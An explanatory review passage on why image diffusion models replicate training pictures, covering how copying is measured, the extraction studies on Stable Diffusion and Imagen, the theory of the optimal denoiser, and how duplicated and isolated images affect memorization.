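# Duplicated and out-of-distribution data as causes of training-image replication in diffusion models, and the proposed remedies

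## What is training-data replication, and how is it measured?

Image diffusion models make pictures by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Early examples from 2022 include OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Most outputs don't closely resemble any single training picture, but occasionally a model reproduces one, or a distinct part of one, almost unchanged. Researchers call this replication. The main suspected causes are pictures that appear many times in the training set and pictures that are very unlike the rest. Testing either suspicion requires a rule for distinguishing copies from lookalikes, and researchers use several.

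Replication matters for privacy and copyright. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion. Of these, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse, and another 61% had no notice but may still have been protected by copyright. Developers have also proposed using diffusion models to protect sensitive images, such as medical scans, by publishing synthetic ones in their place, but this fails if the model reproduces a real patient's scan.

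Courts have begun to consider whether a model that can reproduce its training images contains copies of them. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), an English High Court judge held that Stable Diffusion "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025), although Getty had not argued at trial that it did (Adde, 2026). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal depends on the meaning of "infringing copy" and, as Popple and Acton (2026) explain, will not decide whether the model stores copies.

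### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Training repeats one exercise over and over. The training program takes a clean picture x, which is just a long list of pixel values, and draws two things at random: a time step t between 0 and T, and a sheet of Gaussian noise ε of the same size as the picture. It then mixes picture and noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 at t = 0, where the mixture is the untouched picture, to 0 at t = T, where only noise remains. The network f receives the mixture and the time step and outputs a guess at the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that guess,

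‖ε − f(xₜ, t)‖²

averaged over the pictures in the training set, the time steps and the draws of noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring this average down. Guessing the noise amounts to guessing the picture, because anyone who knows both the mixture and the noise can solve the mixing equation for x, except at the very last time step, where nothing of the picture is left.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the sampler removes part of it, usually adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise, and passes the result to the network again. After enough rounds, a clean image remains. A number called the seed fixes the random draws, so the same model ordinarily produces a different image with a different seed. Stable Diffusion follows the same steps on a compressed representation of the image, which saves computation, and decodes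 the result at the end.

Most commercial models also take text as input, which is called conditioning. A separate network, such as the text half of CLIP (a system that maps pictures and matching texts to nearby vectors), turns the text into numbers, and the denoising network receives these along with the noisy picture. During training, the text is a caption that helps the network work out what lies under the noise. When someone uses the finished model, their prompt takes the caption's place. Many different pictures usually fit the same prompt, so a request for a photograph of a horse on the moon gives different horses from different seeds. If a prompt produces nearly the same picture from many seeds, that picture is probably in the training set. Nasr and colleagues based their method of recovering training pictures on this observation.

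### Replication, memorization and extraction

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, count an output as a replica if it contains an object, in the foreground or the background, that appears identically in a training picture. They ignore small differences like those introduced deliberately during training, such as flips and crops. The object can be a single piece of furniture. When they added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to Stable Diffusion prompts, about a fifth of the outputs showed one particular sofa from the training data, under whatever artwork the prompt had asked for. They exclude imitation of an artist's style because style is hard to define and copyright does not usually cover it.

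Memorization means that a model has stored enough about a single training picture to reproduce it, whether or not it ever does. Replication means that the model outputs the copy. A model may carry traces of a picture that a technical attack can detect and still never produce it by accident. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photographs, show how large the gap between detection and copying can be. With access to a model's internals, they could identify 71% of its training pictures while misidentifying only 1% of the pictures it had not been trained on. When they generated about a million images from sixteen such small models, they found copies of only 1,280 different training pictures, or 2.5% of the dataset. The 71% does not estimate memorization either, because an attack can detect that a picture was in the training set even if the model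 has not stored enough to reproduce it.

Extraction is the deliberate recovery of a training image by prompting a model and filtering its outputs. Nasr and colleagues call an image x extractable if some efficient procedure, without being given x, can obtain from the model an image within a small distance δ of it. They call an image memorized only if it is extractable, which is narrower than the definition just given, and they concede that this leaves out real harms. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a clearly recognisable one, but it was not close to any training image, so it did not count as memorized under their definition.

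### The measures

The distance in that definition is a comparison of pixels. For two images a and b with d pixel values each, scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

and Nasr and colleagues counted a training picture as extracted when an output came within 0.15 of it. For a sense of scale, saving a picture as a JPEG of middling quality moves it by about 0.02 on average, and the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz that Stable Diffusion returned on her name alone lay 0.031 from the original. Nasr and colleagues also attach a number k to each extracted picture: how many pictures in the training set lie within 0.1 of it. The tolerance takes in compression and slight changes of brightness, so k is a count of near-duplicates, and for most of the pictures they extracted it came to a hundred or more.

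Pixel comparison fails when the copy is shifted slightly to one side. The usual alternative is the SSCD score, from a network for self-supervised copy detection. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and its developers trained it to give a picture and an altered version of it nearly the same list. The score is the inner product of two such lists and is high when they are similar. Somepalli and colleagues compared ten candidate networks on ten datasets, and SSCD did best on the five they had built by inserting part of one photograph into another. The common threshold of 0.5 comes from their visual inspection of Stable Diffusion outputs, which found a good deal of copying among those that scored above 0.5 against some training picture.

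Counting the outputs that score above a similarity threshold gives a replication rate. To compare models, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, preferred a single figure called dataset similarity. They take the SSCD score of each output's closest match in the training set, then find the 95th percentile of those scores, which one output in twenty exceeds. An average would barely reflect a few copies among thousands of ordinary pictures. The percentile can also miss rare copying, since a model that copied in only 2% of its outputs could still have a low dataset similarity.

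These metrics don't measure image quality, which also matters because a remedy could prevent copying by ruining the outputs. For quality, most studies report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network, Inception-v3, and compares the centres and spread of the two resulting sets of features; lower scores are better. FID describes the set as a whole and doesn't penalise copying. It can even reward it, since a model that simply returned its training set would score extremely well. Somepalli and colleagues suspected this was why FID improved slightly with a moderate amount of duplicated data.

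### How often did models copy?

Papers repeatedly cite three counts from 2022 and 2023. These counts describe Stable Diffusion as it was then and give little information about the replication rate in any later model.

In the earliest estimate, Somepalli and colleagues drew 9,000 captions at random from LAION, the public collection of web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, and fed them to version 1.4 of the model. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5 with a picture in the part of the collection that they searched. A year later, the same group ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through version 2.1 and searched a much larger share of the training data, around 400 million pictures. About 1,200 outputs, or 1.2%, scored above the threshold.

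Nasr and colleagues wanted to recover as many training pictures as possible, so they began with those most likely to have been memorized. Comparing every pair of training pictures pixel by pixel was impractical, so they converted each picture to a CLIP vector of 512 numbers and treated pairs with very similar vectors as near-duplicates. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in all. To filter these images without using the training pictures, they searched each caption's 500 outputs for a group of at least ten that were nearly identical to one another and ranked the groups by how tightly they clustered. They then compared the best candidates with the training set. This yielded 94 pictures within the 0.15 limit, and 109 once the researchers had also checked the top thousand candidates by eye. The same procedure on Imagen,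 using only the 1,000 most-duplicated prompts, yielded 23.

| Study | Model | Prompts | Outputs | What counted as a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues, 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Random training captions | 9,000 | SSCD above 0.5 against 12 million pictures | About 170 outputs (1.88%) |
| Somepalli and colleagues, 2023 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Real user prompts | 100,000 | SSCD above 0.5 against about 400 million pictures | About 1,200 outputs (1.2%) |
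| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures | 175 million | Pixel distance of 0.15 or less | 94 training pictures (109 with inspection by eye) |

The developers had removed duplicates from the data for version 2.1, but the prompts and the search also changed, so the two rates alone can't show how much of the fall from 1.88% to 1.2% was due to the model itself. Captions from the training data tend to raise the rate, because some contain phrases that the model associates with one particular picture. Searching 12 million pictures instead of 400 million lowers it, because the search misses more of the copies.

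The figure of 94 counts training pictures, so it is not a rate like the percentages. Each of those pictures represents at least ten outputs, so dividing 94 by the 175 million outputs gives a number without much meaning. Dividing it by the 350,000 pictures that Nasr and colleagues attacked gives 0.027%, the share of heavily duplicated pictures that this method could recover. But the criterion was far stricter than the one behind the percentages. The whole frame had to match in its pixels, whereas a single copied object, such as a sofa, can raise an SSCD score. Reports of the training set's size also differ. Nasr and colleagues give it as 160 million pictures, while Somepalli and colleagues describe a first stage with more than two billion and a second with 600 million.

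### Where the measures go wrong

Plain pictures are often close in pixel distance without being copies. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Nasr and colleagues first tried a very strict limit of 0.05, and nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. They then divided an output's distance to the nearest training picture by a multiple of its average distance to the fifty nearest, to test whether it was unusually close to one picture compared with the others nearby. By this measure, a sky 0.06 from its nearest training picture was not a copy, because many others were about as close, while another output at 0.07 was a copy, because almost all other training pictures were more than 0.2 away. Grey backgrounds caused similar trouble with Stable Diffusion, so there they cut each image into sixteen tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles, which meant that two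 images had to agree everywhere to count as the same.

SSCD has a similar weakness. Among the 1,200 outputs that scored above 0.5 in the study of user prompts, Somepalli and colleagues found several that did so only because the picture had a simple texture. SSCD also misses copies of small parts. In one of the group's artificial tests, where half of the original picture survived, it scored 99.9 out of 100 on the standard measure for retrieving the source. When they pasted a single object or background into a different scene, with blurring and colour changes, the score dropped to 67.

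Collages are hard to detect for a geometric reason. Suppose an output combines a car from one training picture with a tree from another. A good detector should place the output close to both sources. But under any ordinary measure of distance, two things that are close to a third are also fairly close to each other, so the detector would have to treat the car picture and the tree picture as similar even though they have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the list of numbers that represents each picture into chunks, comparing the chunks, and keeping only the best match. With DINO, one of the other networks, this method worked slightly better on average than SSCD across all ten datasets, but it also tends to retrieve pictures that share a subject and little else.

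The 2022 search covered only 12 million pictures, less than 0.6% of the training data, so it could not detect copies of the rest. For example, Stable Diffusion readily produced Edvard Munch's "The Scream", which was in the training data but not in the portion searched. Both percentages are therefore probably too low, as Somepalli and colleagues acknowledge in each of their two studies. However, the simple textures raise the estimates, so the 1.2% is not a guaranteed minimum.

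### Tests with a known error rate

A threshold alone does not show how often it would flag a model that had copied nothing. Estimating that rate requires a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores when there is no copying. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, October 2026) supplied two, one for a whole model and one for single images.

The test for a whole model works by swapping labels. Split a pool of pictures at random, train on one half and keep the other half back. If the model has not memorized anything, its outputs have no reason to favour the particular pictures it trained on over equally good pictures from the same pool. So choose any statistic that measures how much closer the outputs lie to the training half, and compute it. Then shuffle the labels "training" and "held back" among the real pictures B times and compute it again after each shuffle. The p-value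 is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + B)

and for a model with no such preference it falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, whatever statistic one chose.

An older test, published by Casey Meehan and colleagues in 2020, lacks this protection. It measures whether outputs lie nearer to the training pictures than fresh real pictures do. Majhi and Bagchi constructed a model that doesn't use its training set and produces points near the centre of the data. Because such points are close to everything, the older test gave a score of −9.8, which indicates copying very strongly (anything beyond about −2 is already notable). The swap test gave p = 0.91, which is no evidence of copying. On 29 small image generators whose behaviour they could check directly, the older test wrongly flagged 10 of the 24 that copied essentially nothing. A swap test that counted only outputs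 extremely close to a real picture flagged none of those 24 and all four that copied heavily; the remaining generator was a borderline case. Stable Diffusion is harder to test because nobody held back a random half of its data. The comparison pictures therefore have to be chosen to resemble the training pictures, and one of Majhi and Bagchi's checks suggests that the resemblance was imperfect.

Their test for single pictures avoids the problem by using controls. They took prompts from MemBench, a benchmark of prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce memorized pictures, and used the 61 original pictures that were still available online. For each picture, they calculated the median SSCD score between it and the outputs of its prompts. They did the same for 300 ordinary captions whose pictures the model had not memorized, and checked how many of these controls scored as high. They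 set the cut-off so that, on average, no more than 5% of the selected pictures should be false alarms, and 36 of the 61 passed.

The old rule, which requires only one output above 0.5, flags 39 of the same 61 pictures. Thirty pictures are on both lists. Most of the nine that only the old rule flags seem to be real copies that appear in a small share of the outputs, so the median misses them. When Majhi and Bagchi repeated their test with each picture's highest score instead of its median, about 46 passed. Only one of 2,365 control outputs crossed 0.5. The threshold was chosen by eye but holds up rather well on this benchmark. The main complaint against it is that nobody could have known its error rate beforehand.

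Random pictures are a poor baseline for detecting replication. An output can resemble its source picture more than a random one because the prompt describes the source. A prompt for a red barn in the snow, for example, will produce something closer to the original red barn than to a random photograph, without any copying. Majhi and Bagchi tried this comparison on the 2,365 controls, where there was no memorization, and got 596 false discoveries.

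The choice of statistic also affects how effective a remedy appears. Adding four random tokens (words or fragments of words) to each prompt lowered the count from 39 to 22 under the old rule and from 36 to 11 under the median test. These results can both be right because the median test measures whether typical outputs are copies, while the old rule also detects a copy that appears only once in twenty tries.

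All of these comparisons on MemBench match an output with the picture whose caption prompted it, which on Stable Diffusion 2 is usually the wrong picture. Majhi and Bagchi took 197 prompts already known to trigger copying, matched each to a training picture by its caption, and generated eight outputs per prompt. Of the 1,576 outputs, 1,184 scored above 0.5 against at least one candidate picture, but only 40 did so against the picture that belonged to their caption. Most of the candidates are product photographs from a flooring company, and 65 of them show the same room with different floors. The model reproduces this shared template, but each caption belongs to only one of the 65 pictures. None of the 197 prompts passed when tested against their assigned pictures, while 189 passed when tested against all the candidates. Majhi and Bagchi treat the second number as descriptive, because their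 control captions were not about flooring and so made an easy comparison.

Signs of this appeared from the start. In the 2022 study, none of the 9,000 outputs matched the image whose caption had been used as the prompt, even when the output plainly copied a different one. Among the 2023 user prompts, Somepalli and colleagues found one asking for a flower made of fire that had led the model to reproduce a training image whose caption mentioned orchids.

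## Why would a model copy a repeated or an isolated image?

The training loss counts every entry in the dataset equally, yet models copy some pictures and not others. The formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible loss, which exists for any finite training set, partly explains why. It shows what happens when a picture occurs many times or lies far from all the others.

### The best possible denoiser

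It helps to rescale the noisy picture. Dividing the mixture xₜ by √aₜ gives

y = x + σε, where σ = √((1 − aₜ) / aₜ)

so y is the clean picture plus noise of strength σ. This strength is very large at the start of generation and falls to zero at the end. Let D(y) stand for the network's guess at the clean picture.

Suppose the training set contains n different pictures x₁, …, xₙ, and picture xᵢ occurs mᵢ times. Any of them could have produced a given y with a suitable draw of noise. Gaussian noise makes small displacements likelier than large ones, and training picks a picture with mᵢ copies mᵢ times as often as a single one. The probability that y came from xᵢ is therefore proportional to

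wᵢ(y) = mᵢ · exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The expected squared error of a guess D at this y is proportional to Σᵢ wᵢ ‖D − xᵢ‖². Setting its derivative to zero gives Σᵢ wᵢ (D − xᵢ) = 0, and so the best guess is

D*(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) xᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ(y)

which is a weighted average of the training pictures. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give an equivalent formula with one term for each entry in the dataset. Grouping identical entries produces the factor mᵢ.

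When σ is very large, every exponential is close to 1, and D* returns roughly the mean of the whole training set. As σ shrinks, the weight moves to the images nearest to y, and finally to the nearest one alone. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) traces these stages in a toy model whose training points lie on a circle. There, D* returns a point near the centre at high noise, a point roughly on the circle at medium noise, and one of the training points at low noise.

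A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would be useless as a generator, because it could only reproduce its training pictures. In *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) proved that generation from such a model ends on a training picture if the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way. Their proof divides the space of pictures into cells, one for each training picture, and each cell contains the points closer to its picture than to any other.

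### Repetition and isolation in one dimension

Suppose each image is a single number. One image, at 0, occurs 100 times in the training set, and another, at 4, occurs once. The noisy input is 4. At σ = 2, the repeated image has weight 100 · exp(−16/8) ≈ 13.5, and the single image has weight 1. The repeated image therefore gets 13.5/14.5, or 93%, of the total weight, even though the input equals the single image.

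| Noise σ | Share of the repeated picture (at 0) | Share of the single picture (at 4) | Best guess for an input of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 93% | 7% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3% | 97% | 3.87 |
| 0.5 | About one part in a trillion | Almost 100% | 4.00 |

At σ = 2, noise has to move the repeated picture two standard deviations to reach 4. That is fairly unlikely for any one copy, but there are a hundred copies. At σ = 0.5, the same move takes eight standard deviations, which is so unlikely that having a hundred copies doesn't compensate.

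Generation begins at high noise, where the repeated picture, at 0, influences the output much more than the single picture does. By the time the noise is low enough for the single picture to have a comparable influence, most runs are already close to 0. If the sampler follows the formula exactly, the outputs occur in the same proportions as the training data, so 100 runs in 101 end at 0.

Real pictures lie farther apart than this because their squared distance adds up over thousands of pixel values. Two colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels whose values typically differ by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, are about 17 units apart. If the input coincides with one of them, a hundred copies of the other outweigh it only when σ is above about 5.5. Repetition has the same effect as before, but at higher noise.

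To see the effect of isolation, suppose every picture occurs once and σ = 1. One picture lies at 10, and its nearest neighbour is at 0. For an input of 10, the neighbour has a negligible relative weight of exp(−50). Even for an input of 7, the best guess is almost exactly 10.

If the training pictures instead form a long row spaced 0.5 apart, an input that coincides with one of them leads the denoiser to give that picture only 20% of the weight. Its two immediate neighbours get 18% each and the next two 12% each. For an input of 0.2, between the pictures at 0 and 0.5, the denoiser's best guess is 0.2, which is not in the training set. Interpolating between training pictures in this way can produce a new one.

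However, crowding prevents copying only while the noise is large relative to the gaps between pictures. Two pictures 0.5 apart are as well separated at σ = 0.05 as two pictures 10 apart are at σ = 1, so the perfect denoiser eventually copies crowded pictures too. A real network avoids copying them only if it departs from the perfect denoiser at low noise.

Repetition and isolation seem to have different effects, though this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Repetition raises the share of unprompted outputs that reproduce a picture. Isolation makes a picture easy to recover once the input points to it, but leaves that share unchanged. A picture that occurs once among 100 million entries would account for one unprompted output in 100 million, however unusual it is.

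A prompt can single out one training picture. Kaiser and Kollmann note that in a model with conditioning, the average includes only the training pictures that satisfy the condition. If only one picture has a certain caption, the average for that caption is that picture, so it is the best guess at every noise level.

### Why uniform repetition changes nothing

If every mᵢ is multiplied by 1,000, the factor cancels from the top and bottom of the formula. Somepalli and colleagues noted in 2022 that a dataset of unique images should therefore yield the same model as one in which every image occurs 1,000 times, given the same number of training updates. If a developer instead kept the number of passes through the dataset fixed, the model would train for 1,000 times as many updates, and the longer training could itself cause copying.

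Repetition favors some images over others only when it is uneven. Somepalli and colleagues suspected that the highly skewed repetition in Stable Diffusion's training data was one of several causes of its copying, along with text conditioning and enough updates to overfit part of the data. They didn't think duplication fully explained the copying, because their own models copied heavily when trained on a few hundred images that were unlikely to include duplicates.

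### Why real networks usually fall short of the minimum

A network has a limited number of weights, and D* depends on every training picture. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the network size needed to represent D* grows with the number of training pictures. The ideal denoiser for the true distribution, from which those pictures are sampled, can be far more compact. But it has a higher training loss than D*, so a network with enough capacity and a strong enough optimiser will tend to copy training pictures.

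Gu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to measure how training-set size and network width affect copying. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A standard model trained on all 50,000 pictures produced no copies among 10,000 outputs. When they trained on 1,000 pictures for ten times as long, over 90% of the outputs were copies. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised the largest training set it could copy this thoroughly from about 1,000 pictures to about 5,000.

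Many of the studies below use the same one-third rule, which misses copies of repeated pictures unless researchers merge the duplicates before measuring. If a picture occurs twice in the training set, the nearest and second-nearest pictures to a copy of it are identical, so the ratio of their distances is 1 and even a perfect copy doesn't count.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tried to predict the size at which a model starts to copy. They generated artificial data from a known mixture of Gaussian clusters so they could calculate the training loss of two reference denoisers. The first is based on the true clusters, and the second stores only as many training points as the model has room for. They hypothesized that a trained model memorizes once the second denoiser has the lower training loss. In their experiments, the predicted size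 matched the size at which copying took over. The theory covers clusters of identical shape and spread, which are much simpler than web photographs.

A network's imprecision also helps prevent copying. Kaiser and Kollmann model an imperfect network by blurring each training point with extra noise of strength δ, so the weights behave as if the noise never fell below δ. In the one-dimensional example, a network with δ = 1 could not distinguish pictures spaced 0.5 apart, and its outputs would fall anywhere along the row. Its outputs near the isolated picture at 10 would mostly land within a unit or two of it, far from any other picture. This blurring therefore protects crowded pictures better than isolated ones.

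The third reason a model may not copy its training images is that developers stop training early. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The networks needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good faces, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps for every picture in the set, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and nearly ten million for 32,768. A larger training set therefore gives developers more time to stop after the pictures become good and before copying begins.

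Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size, even when every training step used the whole set. Under that procedure, all the networks had seen each of their pictures equally often after a given number of steps, so the delay was not due to each picture appearing less often in a larger set. They attribute it to D* changing very abruptly between training pictures at low noise, while neural networks learn smooth functions first.

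Another experiment, in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), supports this order of events. Two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces at first generated increasingly similar images, as one would expect if both were learning what faces have in common. The images diverged when each model began to reproduce its own training set. In a related series of models, the share of outputs that were copies by the end of training ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones.

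Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, conclude that early stopping largely explains why large models don't memorize. They consider limited capacity a weaker explanation because commonly used networks are large enough to memorize. They conjecture that in most practical setups, reaching the copying stage would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows.

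The theory accounts well for the many pictures that Stable Diffusion never returns, but not for the hundred or so that it does. It gives the whole dataset a single memorization time, so it would have to distinguish between pictures to explain why a model copies some long before the rest.

### Models that memorize only part of their data

In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple denoiser with a single hidden layer, trained on well-separated clusters of pictures. If a cluster has many different members, the network can store the main directions in which they vary, and it then generates new members. A cluster of one repeated picture has no variation, so the network can store only the picture itself. They proved that the training loss has a local minimum at which the model memorises the duplicates and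 generalises on other clusters.

The proof shows that such a solution exists, but training may not find it. When Zhang and colleagues trained their small network on data with duplicates, though, it did learn both kinds of weights. They also found signs of this difference in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where memorized pictures produced large activations in a few units and other pictures produced more even ones. The spread of the activations separated 500 memorized samples from 500 ordinary ones with a score of 0.987, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the idea that one model can hold both kinds of picture, but it doesn't show that duplication caused the difference.

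For isolated pictures, the corresponding theory comes from Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They treat a trained model as if it blurred every training point over a fixed radius h. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn training picture falls within h of some location, and P the number of pictures in the training set. The probability that none of them falls there is

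(1 − p)^P

which is close to 1 when P·p is far below 1, and close to 0 when P·p is large. In pictures with very many pixels, the change from one case to the other becomes abrupt. Where coverage is high, the blurred points overlap and the model interpolates. Where it is low, each training point stands alone and the model reproduces it. The same model can therefore copy in one region and generalise in another.

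Merger and Goldt trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10 and CelebA and found that copying rose gradually with a picture's distance from its ten nearest neighbours, without the sharp threshold their theory predicts. The theory also assumes independent draws from a smooth distribution, in which exact duplicates never occur. A hundred copies of one picture would raise the count of neighbours without giving the model different pictures to interpolate between. Coverage therefore has to mean different pictures nearby, or the theory would wrongly predict that repeating a picture protects it from being copied.

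In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained models on strings from an artificial grammar that builds each string from parts, and those parts from smaller parts, with some parts much more common than others. The 20,000 training strings were all different, out of more than six billion possible ones. They recorded when each training string first appeared among 100,000 outputs. Strings made of common parts appeared before those made of rare parts, and the models reproduced fragments before whole strings. Among 10,000 CelebA portraits, those with common combinations of attributes were also reproduced earlier.

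The formula for D* can't explain this result, because it gives every unique string the same weight. It describes the end of training, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues studied what happens during training. Their explanation is that common features contribute to the loss at almost every step, so the model learns them sooner. This kind of repetition remains even after duplicate pictures are removed.

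The two findings may still be compatible, because the measurements differ. When a picture first appears among a fixed number of outputs depends partly on how often the model produces anything like it, which favours common pictures. Merger and Goldt took the outputs that were already nearest to a given training picture and measured what fraction were copies. That fraction is closer to a measure of how easily the model recovers a picture once the input already leads towards it, and isolation should matter most in that case. The papers also define rarity differently, one by the features a picture contains and the other by its distance in pixels. A fair test would apply both measures to the same trained model.

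### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that learning well may require memorizing rare examples, whereas the explanations above treat memorization as a failure to generalise. His argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. He counts an example's label as memorized if the classifier gets it right when trained with that example but probably wouldn't without it.

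Photographs of birds, for instance, fall into many small groups by species, angle and setting. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, a distribution called a long tail. In a dataset of n pictures, some groups will be represented by a single picture. If such a group makes up about 1/n of all the pictures in the world, more of its members will turn up later, and memorizing that picture's label helps to classify them. If the group is far rarer, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. A classifier can't distinguish these cases from one example, so to avoid missing the useful examples it has to memorize the useless ones as well.

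Feldman calculated how much accuracy a classifier can lose by not memorizing rare examples. He took 50,000 possible items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the entries occur only once. A classifier that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang later estimated the influence of individual training examples on standard image benchmarks and found that memorization significantly improved accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features.

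It is doubtful how far this argument applies to image generators. A classifier can memorize that one odd photograph shows a heron without storing the photograph, whereas a generator that memorizes stores the picture itself. Marion and Wu add that a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new pictures, but a diffusion model that fits its data perfectly can only make copies. The argument is also weaker at high noise, where a rare picture hardly affects the best guess. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect that a model trained to cover rare subjects well will be under some pressure to memorize them, even when each occurs only once.

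## Does repeating an image in the training set make copying more likely?

Repeating an image in the training set makes copying more likely. In controlled experiments, models copy images that occur many times in the training set and almost none of the others. But most of the heavily repeated images never appear in the outputs, and a model trained on only a few hundred images will copy them even if each occurs once. The earliest evidence came from counting how often the images that Stable Diffusion copied occur in its training data.

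### Duplicate counts of copied pictures

In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues took 1,000 random training images and counted the near-duplicates of each, defined as images with an SSCD score above 0.95. The average was 11.6. They then generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion, found the closest training image to each one, and counted the near-duplicates of those matches. The average was only 3.1. But for outputs that scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for a copy, the closest matches had an average of 34.1 near-duplicates.

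The low figure of 3.1 probably comes, at least in part, from the way the two groups were sampled. A picture with 100 copies is 100 times as likely to turn up in a random draw from the dataset as a picture with one, which pushes up the average of 11.6. If 99 pictures occur once and one occurs 100 times, the average is about 2 copies per picture, but a random draw from the 199 entries gives a picture with 51 copies on average. In a search for the closest match, extra copies don't make a picture more likely to be chosen, because they all score the same. Most outputs are new images, so their closest match is whichever training picture looks most like them, however many copies it has.

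A model that returned training pictures in proportion to their number of entries, as the perfect denoiser does without a prompt, would copy pictures with an average of about 11.6 duplicates. The copied pictures averaged 34.1, about three times as many, so copying seems to rise faster than the number of duplicates. This estimate is rough. If the 34.1 comes from the same 1,000 outputs, only about 19 of them would have passed the threshold, and a few extremely common pictures could dominate the average.

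The images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion were even more heavily duplicated, mostly with at least 100 near-duplicates. A model can therefore reproduce an image almost exactly even when only 100 of the 160 million training images they counted, less than one in a million, are copies of it.

However, Nasr and colleagues had searched only the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures, because earlier work on language models had found that repeated text was far more likely to be memorized. Such a search will mostly find copies of duplicated pictures, and they warn that their result gives only an upper bound on the role of duplication. It can't show how much less often models copy unique pictures.

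A search for copies of unique images could easily miss them. Suppose Stable Diffusion copied unique images at a hundredth of the rate it copied duplicated ones. An attack on 350,000 unique images, using another 175 million outputs, would then find about one copied image on average. Yet if 100 million of the training images were unique, the model could reproduce about 270 of them, more than the 94 duplicated images that Nasr and colleagues found. Unique images could therefore be copied at a much lower rate than duplicated ones and still account for more of the copied images.

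The search of Google's Imagen has the same weakness. It covered only the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures and recovered 23 (2.3%), while the Stable Diffusion search recovered 94 of 350,000 (0.027%). Nasr and colleagues took the difference as evidence that copying depends on things like model size, training time and dataset size. Imagen has 2 billion trained weights and Stable Diffusion has 890 million. But the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the ranking of duplicated pictures. If all 94 of its recovered pictures had been among its own top 1,000, the rate there would have been 9.4%, well above Imagen's.

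Some evidence suggests that copying in Stable Diffusion is concentrated among the most-duplicated images. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) took a hundred of the most-duplicated pictures in the English-language part of LAION, generated nine images from each caption and inspected the results by eye. They found numerous exact copies, including one of a picture with more than 5,000 duplicates and another with about 2,000. Given the caption of one photograph of Sylvester Stallone, the model produced the same image from every seed. Finding several copies among a hundred pictures suggests a much higher rate than 0.027%, although judging by eye is a looser test than the one Nasr and colleagues used.

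### Experiments that set the number of copies

Pictures that occur often on the web include logos, film posters and product photographs, some of which might be easier for a model to learn even without repetition. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the picture's content, researchers have to choose the pictures and set the number of copies.

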